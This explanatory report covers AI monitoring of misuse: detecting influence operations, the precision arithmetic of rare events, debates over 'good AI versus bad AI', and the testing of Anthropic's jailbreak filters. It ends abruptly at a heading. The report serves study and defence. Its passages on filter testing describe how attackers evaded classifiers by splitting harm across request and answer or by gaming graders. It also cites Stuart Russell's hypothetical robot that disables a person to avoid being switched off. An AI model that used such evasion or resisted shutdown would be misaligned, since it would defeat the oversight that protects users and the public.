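# Using AI to detect harmful AI-generated activity: the case for it, the evidence and the limits

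## What is AI-assisted monitoring, and how is its accuracy measured?

AI-assisted monitoring means using an AI system, here called a monitor, to read the activity of users or of other AI systems and flag what may be harmful. In 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic banned a customer who had used its chatbot, Claude, to run more than a hundred fake Facebook and X accounts for political clients. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators found the operation with AI tools that summarise and group large numbers of conversations, and with classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories such as harmful and harmless.

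AI companies, social media platforms and outside researchers now use monitors of this kind. How far a flag can be trusted depends on what data the monitor had and how rare the target activity is.

### Where a monitor can sit

A model provider, a company that runs an AI model for others to use, can read users' prompts and the model's answers. It can therefore see signs of a campaign early, such as a request for a hundred invented biographies, before any fake account posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes finding some campaigns "while the operation is still being built". Once a campaign goes live, the company loses sight of it and relies on public sources and data from other companies. A provider also cannot see how people use a rival's model, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language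 Models in Influence Operations*, expected propagandists to move towards such tools, which would let providers surface "only a small subset of campaigns".

A social media platform has different data from an AI provider. It can see posts, the accounts behind them and the timing of their activity, but it usually cannot tell what instructions produced a post. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported bans on ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In August, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts (accounts run by software), 200 of which posted anti-AI content. The two finds may be unrelated, and checking would take both OpenAI's records of the instructions and X's records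 of the accounts that posted. Goldstein and Lohn proposed this kind of check, in which a provider could search its own logs for posts from networks that a platform had already removed.

Academics, journalists and campaign groups work only from public posts, often through an incomplete feed. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied tweets about the 2019 British election. Twitter's data interface recorded every retweet as if it came straight from the original author, so the researchers had to guess the real path from lists of who followed whom. They could label accounts as coordinated, but the data did not show whether those accounts were fake. Outsiders still find operations. Anthropic, for example, traced a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project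 All Eyes on Wagner.

### Machine-made, harmful or secretly coordinated?

Whether a machine made a piece of content, whether the content is harmful, and whether it is part of hidden coordination are separate questions, though public discussion often treats them as one. Content can meet any one of these tests and fail the other two.

A blogger who asks a chatbot for search keywords gets AI-generated text that harms nobody and involves nobody else. In Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, an Anthropic employee used this example to explain what was wrong with a network of spammers who had made similar requests across many accounts. Each request looked acceptable on its own. A man who posts a death threat to his neighbour under his own name causes harm, but he wrote the threat himself and nobody organised it.

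Hidden coordination without machine text or harmful content sounds like the oddest case, and OpenAI reported one in October 2026. As Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, recounts, Russian operatives appeared to control a research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America through a fabricated identity. The centre recruited local people who seem to have had no idea whom they were working for, and much of its output appeared to be their own original research. An honest article on migration is harmless to read. The deception lay in who had commissioned it. (The operation as a whole, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named "Dark Clark", did use ChatGPT for other things, including fake leaked documents.)

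These distinctions limit what any accuracy figure can mean. An AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, addresses only the first question, and a perfect one would still flag the blogger and pass the research centre. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) similarly argues that even perfect detection of synthetic video and voice would not prevent fraud if the warning came too late or the victim ignored it. In one case it cites, an impostor posed as a Ferrari executive, and the target stopped the attack without any audio analysis, by testing for knowledge shared with the real executive.

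An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Definitions vary in their details. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, used "information operations" to mean "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". Anthropic's 2026 definition also covers attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of individuals, and under it concealment is typical but not required.

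Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower category, defined by platforms, in which accounts work together while posing as independent people. Meta has reworded its rule several times. An early version required several accounts or pages working in concert, with fake accounts at the centre. A later one added that the operators must primarily seek to manipulate public debate. The current text of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy drops that condition and requires that false identities be central and that operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the rule "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network can break it even if everything it posts is true. Di Marco and colleagues point out that memes, hashtags and viral trends make real people act in similar ways without anyone directing them. A monitor that looks only for similar behaviour will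 therefore flag enthusiastic fans as well as fake accounts.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Most classifiers give each item a score. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags everything that scores at or above it. Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the monitor flags. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate instead, which is 100% minus recall.
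- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any monitoring takes place.

With a lower threshold, the system flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but according to Google's machine-learning course, not every increase does, because a higher threshold also removes some correct flags.

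Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all items that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to influence operations, so the base rate is 0.1%. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9,500 of those 10,000 accounts. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,990,000, or 99,900 innocent accounts, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The table shows results for different values of the two rates on the same platform.

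| Recall | False positive rate | Operation accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 99,900 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 999 | 83.3% |

Raising recall to 100% barely changes precision, but cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold raises it from 9% to 90%. At that lower rate, the detector could miss half the operation accounts and five out of six of its flags would still be correct. Precision depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, and *HALLMARK* (2026) makes the same point about AI tools that check for faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, roughly 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1, one of the models it tested, are false alarms.

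Other monitors also raise many false alarms when the activity they look for is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated their precision when 1% of images are synthetic. One detector reached 57%, but an ensemble of several detectors reached only 13% because its false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors for unethical behaviour, assumed a base rate of 8%, far higher than 0.1%, and two of the models still raised more false alarms than correct ones.

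On the imaginary platform, reviewing 109,400 flags at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. If the platform banned every flagged account without review, 99,900 innocent people would lose their accounts. Running a second monitor over only the flagged accounts would cost less than human review. If the second monitor has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, 9,025 operation accounts and 999 innocent ones would remain flagged, raising precision to 90%. But independent errors are hard to achieve. If both monitors misclassify very busy people as bots, the second won't correct those errors.

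Low recall on individual accounts may also be acceptable when investigators are looking for a network, since one correct flag can lead them to the rest of it. Anthropic used what it recovered from a single Claude customer to map an operation that targeted Malaysia with about a thousand fake X accounts.

### Why test scores flatter

If the earlier detector, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, is tested on 5,000 operation accounts and 5,000 innocent ones, it flags 4,750 of the first group and 50 of the second, for a precision of 99%. The same detector's precision on live traffic was 9%, because operation accounts are much rarer there. Recall and false positive rate can carry over from a test to real use if the test accounts resemble real ones, but precision carries over only if the test also has the same base rate. *HALLMARK* notes that a benchmark can still show which of two tools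 will have the better precision, even when the precision it reports is far too high.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure. On the imaginary platform, the detector is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate. Google's course advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data.

Published test data is often very different from the activity on a real platform. *MAG-Bot* (2026), a system for spotting social media bots, drew on 2,000 bots and 2,000 humans, and its final test set held 421 bots and 164 humans. A program that labeled every account a bot would score 72% precision on that test set, with perfect recall.

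Testing a detector on so few humans also cannot show that its false positive rate is low. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector that wrongly flags none of 164 innocent accounts could still have a true false positive rate as high as 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent accounts with none wrongly flagged.

Measured accuracy also depends on which innocent accounts are included in the test. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling inflates bot-detection scores, and recommends testing on people who post as often as bots do but show no signs of coordination. The data on state-backed campaigns that Di Marco and colleagues used partly meets this recommendation, because its control group consists of users who posted with the same hashtags in the same period.

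AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common way to sum up a classifier's performance in one number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes AUC useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. But AUC does not depend on the base rate, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work from 2015 showing that precision changes with the base rate while these curves do not.

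AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no platform could use in practice. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.95, whose scores for harmful and harmless accounts form two bell curves of equal width, catches half the harmful accounts at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.01% false positive rate, it catches about 8% of them, or about 820 of the 10,000 on the imaginary platform, and wrongly flags 999 innocent accounts.

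*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed false positive rate below 10%. That limit is fine for comparing monitors, but applied to 10 million accounts it would allow nearly a million false alarms.

Their study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) shows that AUC also does not measure timing. In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email and sends out the stolen data at message 68. A first flag at message 71 is too late to stop the theft, but conventional scoring gives it full credit. When users had split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, the better monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 set-ups did poorly at raising their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job.

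All these measures need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which items are harmful. A platform can estimate precision in live use by having people check a sample of the flagged items. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what the monitor missed. In the worked example, the 500 missed accounts are among 9.9 million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to examine nearly 20,000 accounts, on average, to come across one missed account, and they would then have to recognise it. In practice, researchers measure recall against operations that somebody has already caught. Goldstein and Lohn warned that these may be the ones that are easy to catch, and that nobody has a good idea of how many operations are running in total.

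## Why would stronger AI be the right defence?

The proposal predates ChatGPT and was already being discussed on 10 April 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing on privacy and Russian interference in elections. According to the official transcript, he said that in Facebook's early years staff reviewed bad posts after users reported them, because the company had no AI that could do so. By 2018 AI tools were finding some kinds of bad content before anyone complained. He said that of the ISIS and al-Qaida material Facebook took down, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Hate speech was harder to detect because it depends on nuances that differ between languages, but he was optimistic that AI would handle some of those within five to ten years.

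Zuckerberg's plan also relied on people, with more than 20,000 due to be working on security and content review at Facebook by the end of the year. He called the contest with Russian operators an "arms race". The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in his testimony and said he could not say when or how it would solve Facebook's problems. NDTV reported experts' objections that his successes were limited cases in which geography helped and human moderators still made the final decision.

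Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, made a broader claim that covered harmful AI as well as harmful posts. In January 2024, TIME asked him what would happen if companies gave powerful models away and attack proved easier than defence. LeCun answered that well-meaning people had to stay ahead by progressing faster than those with bad intentions. After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". When the interviewer asked about a person who builds an AI to dominate others, LeCun said that smarter, good AIs would take it down, "the same way we have police or armies."

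AI companies, defence researchers and governments have since taken up versions of the idea. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described AI as a "force multiplier" for its human investigators, and the company's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) lists tools for detecting and exposing covert operations as part of its mission. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work in Dutch and Australian defence research, warn that AI-driven operations could overwhelm human defenders, so AI seems an inevitable part of the answer. In France, a December 2021 decree lets the state agency against foreign digital interference process personal data automatically as it searches public posts, according to VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*. In *The fundamental rights risks of countering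 cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) see a growing number of projects to build AI that detects and counters manipulation campaigns autonomously, and examine the risks to people's rights.

These proposals differ in how much they would leave to the AI, but the general argument needs four premises:

1. Machine-made activity exceeds what people can review.
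2. Better models recognise harm better.
3. Defenders will have better models, data and computing power than attackers.
4. Defenders can turn a detection into effective action.

### Too much for people to read

Facebook had more than 2 billion users in 2018, so Zuckerberg's 20,000 staff came to about one for every 100,000 users. At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in January 2025, LeCun said that having people review what users report "just doesn't scale", particularly if the reviewers must together speak every language in the world.

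Generative AI makes the mismatch worse. In an operation that OpenAI named "High Five" and described in its June 2025 report, a marketing firm in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write political comments of up to about ten words each. Its network posted thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook. A model can write such a comment faster than a person can judge it.

Slow review can also do harm. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) discuss AI swarms, which are groups of many AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to responses. A swarm could harass a journalist or politician in what looks like a spontaneous wave of criticism. They argue that the target may have left public life by the time a monitoring team works out that the wave is artificial.

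Automation could also spare reviewers from looking at disturbing material, but only if the software removes it without human review. In the system Zuckerberg described, AI flagged a post and a person looked at it before Facebook took it down, so that person still saw the beheading video. Without that review, though, no one would catch the software's mistakes before posts were removed.

However, a large volume of posts need not do much damage. None of the High Five comments that OpenAI found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The operation aimed several hundred comments at one news post that drew about 23,000 comments. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. LeCun made a similar point in TIME's 2023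 interview *Yann LeCun*, saying that open models had been around for years without any massive use for disinformation. If most AI-generated posts reach nobody, a platform could leave them up and have its staff review only those that spread.

But investigators still have to find the operations that matter, and some may have reached few people only because they were caught early. OpenAI's June 2025 report covers ten cases from three months. A small team can read ten cases closely, but not all the ChatGPT traffic around them. The volume of activity is therefore a strong reason to use AI to search for harmful operations, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what to remove.

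### Recognising harm

LeCun's evidence that better models recognise more harm comes from Facebook's record. In the 2023 interview he said that Facebook had detected about 25% of hate speech automatically five years earlier, and that AI had automatically taken down 95% of it in the previous year. At Davos he gave similar figures of 20 to 25% for late 2017 and 96% later. He credited the whole improvement to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Older classifiers needed many labelled examples in each language. A transformer trained on text in many languages can apply what it learns from examples in one language to others with few examples. That mattered because Facebook also had no moderators for some of those languages, including some spoken in countries with ethnic conflicts.

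Zuckerberg's 99% was a share of the terrorist content that Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much the company missed. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts and AI had flagged 990 of them first, the figure would be 99% whether the company had missed ten other posts or 100,000. Recall also counts the missed posts. LeCun's wording leaves it unclear which kind of figure his 95% was. If it was a share of removals, it measures how much work passed from people to software, not how much hate speech was still on the site.

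LeCun also conceded at Davos that Meta "probably went too far" and removed many acceptable posts, and he said the company was changing its thresholds. Some of the rise from 25% to 96% may therefore reflect lower thresholds rather than better models. He described lowering the threshold in countries where violence threatens or an election is near. Even with a better model, a company would still have to decide how much legitimate debate to give up for calm.

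A harder problem is that the text a model reads may contain no sign of harm. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A stronger model that sees only the request still lacks that context.

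A detector can do better if it has more context. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on Russian users who had asked ChatGPT for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. A request for a post about a think tank's latest article looks ordinary. But investigators went on to check the institute's website and found that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The case is good evidence that context helps, but OpenAI did not report how much of the tracing its AI tools did, so it is only weak evidence that a stronger model would help.

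### Staying ahead of the attacker

In 2024, LeCun argued that defenders would have the better AI if companies released their models openly, because research would then move as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". Defenders can also have better data, because people who use a company's model for a covert operation leave records of their work with that company. OpenAI found Chinese-language accounts that were generating comments for one such operation. The people behind them had also used ChatGPT to draft a performance review that described in detail how they had built and run the operation.

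The TIME interviewer challenged the comparison with police, saying that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which the good side would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that police hold the legal monopoly in the US too, yet Americans can buy a gun anywhere and many people have very powerful weapons. "And that's going well?" the interviewer asked. LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to the lives of North Americans than AI. He added that anyone can imagine ways for AI to go wrong, and that the question was whether there is a way for it to go right.

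His answer shows that policing can continue when the public is armed, but the analogy depends on the police winning because their weapons are better, which he does not show. Police also rely on courts, prisons and knowing who a suspect is, and these are largely unavailable against an anonymous operator abroad.

Open-weight models make the worry concrete. Researchers tested eight language models for NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* and found exploitable weaknesses in every one, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. They saw acute risks in open models from which someone had stripped the safety controls. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, grants in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open-weight models speed up safety research and spread power more widely, but he argues that nobody can keep bad actors from using them. LeCun accepts part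 of this. At Davos he said that Meta trains its open models to avoid toxic answers, but that there is a limit to how well this works, because some inputs take a model outside what that training covered. (Such an input is a jailbreak if it gets the model to produce what its maker meant it to refuse.)

LeCun opposes protecting a lead by keeping the best models from other people. In June 2026, when the United States was blocking foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, he compared the policy to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). There is a defensive case for his position too, since such a rule also shuts out foreign platforms and researchers who are trying to catch operations. But without restrictions, defenders can keep their lead only by moving faster.

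Having the stronger model may also matter less than LeCun thinks. Last year's free model is good enough for an operator who wants ten-word comments praising a president. Defenders have a firmer advantage in their control of the platform. They can see the timing and connections of every account and close any of them, whatever model the operator uses.

However, a platform may not want to use that power. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often cannot tell a sophisticated bot from a person, so they do not leave in protest. They suggest financial pressure, such as removing non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

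### Why good swarms cannot cancel bad ones

"My good AI against your bad AI" could mean a monitor that looks for fake accounts, or it could mean AI accounts that argue back. Schroeder and colleagues consider the second idea, that well-meaning swarms could simply counter malicious ones, and give two reasons to doubt it.

Using AI to argue back against manipulators has two problems. First, social media often rewards outrage, fear and group identity, so a manipulator's material tends to spread further than a careful or civil reply. Second, honest actors can't use the deception that makes a malicious swarm of AI-run accounts work. Such a swarm gets much of its influence from seeming to be many independent people who agree. A health ministry that ran a thousand invented citizens to defend a vaccine would be running an influence operation itself. If it labelled the accounts as its own, they would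 no longer look like independent people.

The honest side also could not make up the difference with volume. According to the article, if defensive agents flooded a platform, human voices could disappear among synthetic ones, which is the collapse the defenders were trying to prevent.

The article argues from incentives, offers no experiment that sets one swarm against the other, and says only that these factors "might" tilt the contest. Some evidence points the other way. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and the article cites that work both as a reason for alarm and in support of AI agents that spread accurate information. An openly labelled AI may persuade people quite well in conversation and still lose a contest for attention in a feed.

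Schroeder and colleagues therefore keep a small role for defensive agents. These would act only after someone had detected and verified manipulation, and all their messages would be clearly labelled and watermarked. An independent body would oversee them under criteria that the public could audit. Schroeder and colleagues still call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. Their other proposals rely on detecting coordination and on stronger proof of who is behind an account, where the contest between attackers and defenders is already asymmetrical.

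### From a flag to a result

Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that new AI tools had helped Facebook remove tens of thousands of fake accounts before they could do significant harm around the French and German elections and a Senate race in Alabama. A detection can also expose more than the activity that triggered it, as happened with the promotional posts for the Burke Institute.

But bans often do not last. After OpenAI banned the first High Five accounts, the same operator apparently tried several times to return, and the June 2025 report has a separate case headed "Recidivist Influence Activity". OpenAI does not allow access from Russia at all, and the Burke Institute's promoters got in anyway. Most of their campaign did not depend on ChatGPT, since the website's articles and country reports came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators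 may use different AI models at different points in their work, so a ban by one company can leave the rest of an operation running. LeCun's picture of good AIs "taking down" bad ones applies least well to open-weight models. A platform can close the accounts that post such a model's output, but the model stays on the operator's computer.

The best reply is that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. Schroeder and colleagues say that technical defences should aim to make operations more complicated and expensive, and to make discovery more likely and more damaging to the operator. By that standard, a ban can succeed even if the operator comes back, as long as returning takes enough time and money. It is hard to tell from published cases whether it does. OpenAI judged that the High Five operation had little impact, but that might have been true without a ban.

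Publicity can also help the attacker. Some operators may welcome exposure, according to Schroeder and colleagues, because news of a fake campaign makes people distrust what they read. Others could accuse real opponents of being bots, and a monitor that wrongly flags a real activist would make that accusation more believable.

### A defender that can go wrong

The police comparison goes back at least to 2019, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece playing down the danger of an AI takeover. In the Facebook discussion that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a toy example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button even if the person is very unlikely to use the switch, and even though nobody gave the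 robot hatred or an instinct for survival.

LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would build such a machine without safeguards, and that they could correct its objective when problems appeared. He added that, if all else failed, a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first "will win every time", given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador imagined protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio, summarising the debate, took Russell to mean that the protectors could have faulty objectives too, and would be armed.

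LeCun answered that the defenders would resemble police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. That boundary is hard to keep on social media, because a monitor that closes accounts also affects the people who own them. In the worked example of a platform with 10 million accounts, 99,900 of the people affected were innocent.

The two men also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun noted that the company had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the bad effects, which to him showed that people can correct an objective. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Meta later corrected its hate-speech filters in much the same way, changing the thresholds after the filters had removed too much. LeCun's approach of correcting mistakes as they appear is reasonable for moderation, because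 a platform can restore a post or an account, though the debate may have moved on by then. It is less reassuring when a monitor has to stop an AI agent from doing something irreversible.

LeCun also suggested that AI could set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a pair of neural networks, one of which produces fakes while the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a discriminator that no longer learns does not work because the first network settles on one narrow kind of output. A monitor that nobody updates has a similar weakness, because an operator can keep adapting to it.

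LeCun, now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, gave another reason for caution in April 2026, when he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). If he is right, the warning applies to a defensive agent that takes down other systems on its own, but less so to a classifier that passes its flags to a person.

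### What would test the argument

All four premises are at least partly empirical. To test whether people need AI to cope with the volume, a company could give two teams of investigators the same traffic and hours, let only one team use AI, and count the real operations each team finds. To test recognition, researchers could run older and newer models on the same material at a fixed false positive rate, including languages with few examples and operations absent from all the models' training data. Repeating the test with and without each account's history would separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more information.

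The defenders' lead is fairly easy to track by comparing the models they use with the best ones anyone can download. Testing whether the lead helps would require a team with only the downloadable models to try to get past monitors built on the stronger ones. If that team usually succeeded, LeCun's argument from speed would fail even with a lead of several years.

Effective action is the hardest to test, because platforms rarely leave a known operation running for comparison. Platforms could still record how soon banned operators return, how much money and effort returning takes, and how many people the operators reach afterwards. When a platform removes many networks in stages, researchers could compare the networks already removed with those not yet removed.

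Researchers cannot determine by experiment how many innocent users a platform may acceptably suspend to stop one operation, or whether a government should run AI agents that argue with its citizens.

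## How well do AI companies' filters catch harmful requests and answers?

An AI company can use a classifier like those described earlier to check a request before its model answers, and to check the answer while the model is still writing it. Unlike an investigator, this filter has to decide almost at once, usually sees only one conversation, and blocks an answer without anyone reviewing the decision.

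Companies have built their strongest filters against a few severe dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. These filters do little against influence operations, because a request for a ten-word political comment falls outside all of those categories. Companies also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, and the filters are a further barrier in case a jailbreak gets past that training.

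Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as ways of prompting that work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Such a jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, because they need many correct answers in a row and often cannot tell when one is wrong.

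### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe how the company builds its "constitutional classifiers", named after a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is acceptable and which is not. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Without the list of permitted topics, the filter refused too many harmless questions.

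Anthropic then generates the training examples with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be useful but never trained to refuse. This model writes questions for every category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless questions and trains two language models on the whole collection, one to judge users' messages and one to judge Claude's replies.

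The output classifier has to check the answer continuously because a chatbot displays it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the classifier waited for the full answer, it would either delay the answer or act after the user had seen it. So after each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

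Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let pₖ be the classifier's estimate after k tokens. Training then reduces this quantity:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from the correct label. The sum applies this penalty after every token, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total. The λ term preserves the model's general ability to predict text, which helps stop it from fitting the training examples too closely. During training, Anthropic gradually replaces pₖ with the highest estimate so far, because in live use a single high score ends the answer for good.

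The last step is to choose the thresholds. Anthropic searched for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. For instance, the filter could raise the refusal rate on one collection of real multi-turn chats by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early prototype of the company's filters by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get all ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range about 3,200 to 7,400). An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and none of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered. When the researchers required about as much detail as the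 unguarded model gave, no participant got more than six questions answered, even across all of their reports.

That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refused everything would have done even better, so the result was weak evidence about filters a company could use.

Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller models as classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), automated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter required 23.7% more computing. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase.

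People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, whereas the 4.4% comes from testing the later version on prompts that software had assembled in advance.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge, which is within the range of effort that had produced no universal jailbreak in the earlier programme.

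Red-teaming can prove that a filter has a weakness but not that it has none, because testers search with limited time, money and feedback. The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept setting it off. But the advertised prizes were $10,000 and $20,000, and a government or a well-funded group could spend far more.

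The count also depends on what the organisers accept as a success. In the earlier programme, many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to match many items on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also left out one report that had looked universal, because a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. That is fair if the aim is to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

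Sharma and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets some answers is still far from having a weapon. Based on their most successful participant, they suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process had ten steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). But the chances are probably not independent, and an attacker can retry failed steps or look up the missing parts elsewhere. The ten test questions also differed a lot in difficulty. Four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than thirty contained one to the easiest.

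### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports what Anthropic found when it kept testing its own filter with attacks. The filter checked requests and answers separately, and attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. Four of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions in the new test, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. These jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find.

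These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. A novice using them would therefore have received many more wrong answers. Defenders may not be able to rely on this for long. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

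Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it, because an odd phrase in an answer can look innocent on its own. Red-teamers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this version, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. Only one of the two worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. But the new filter used 50% more compute than the old one, because a larger model had to check every answer as Claude wrote it.

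### Two stages and a probe

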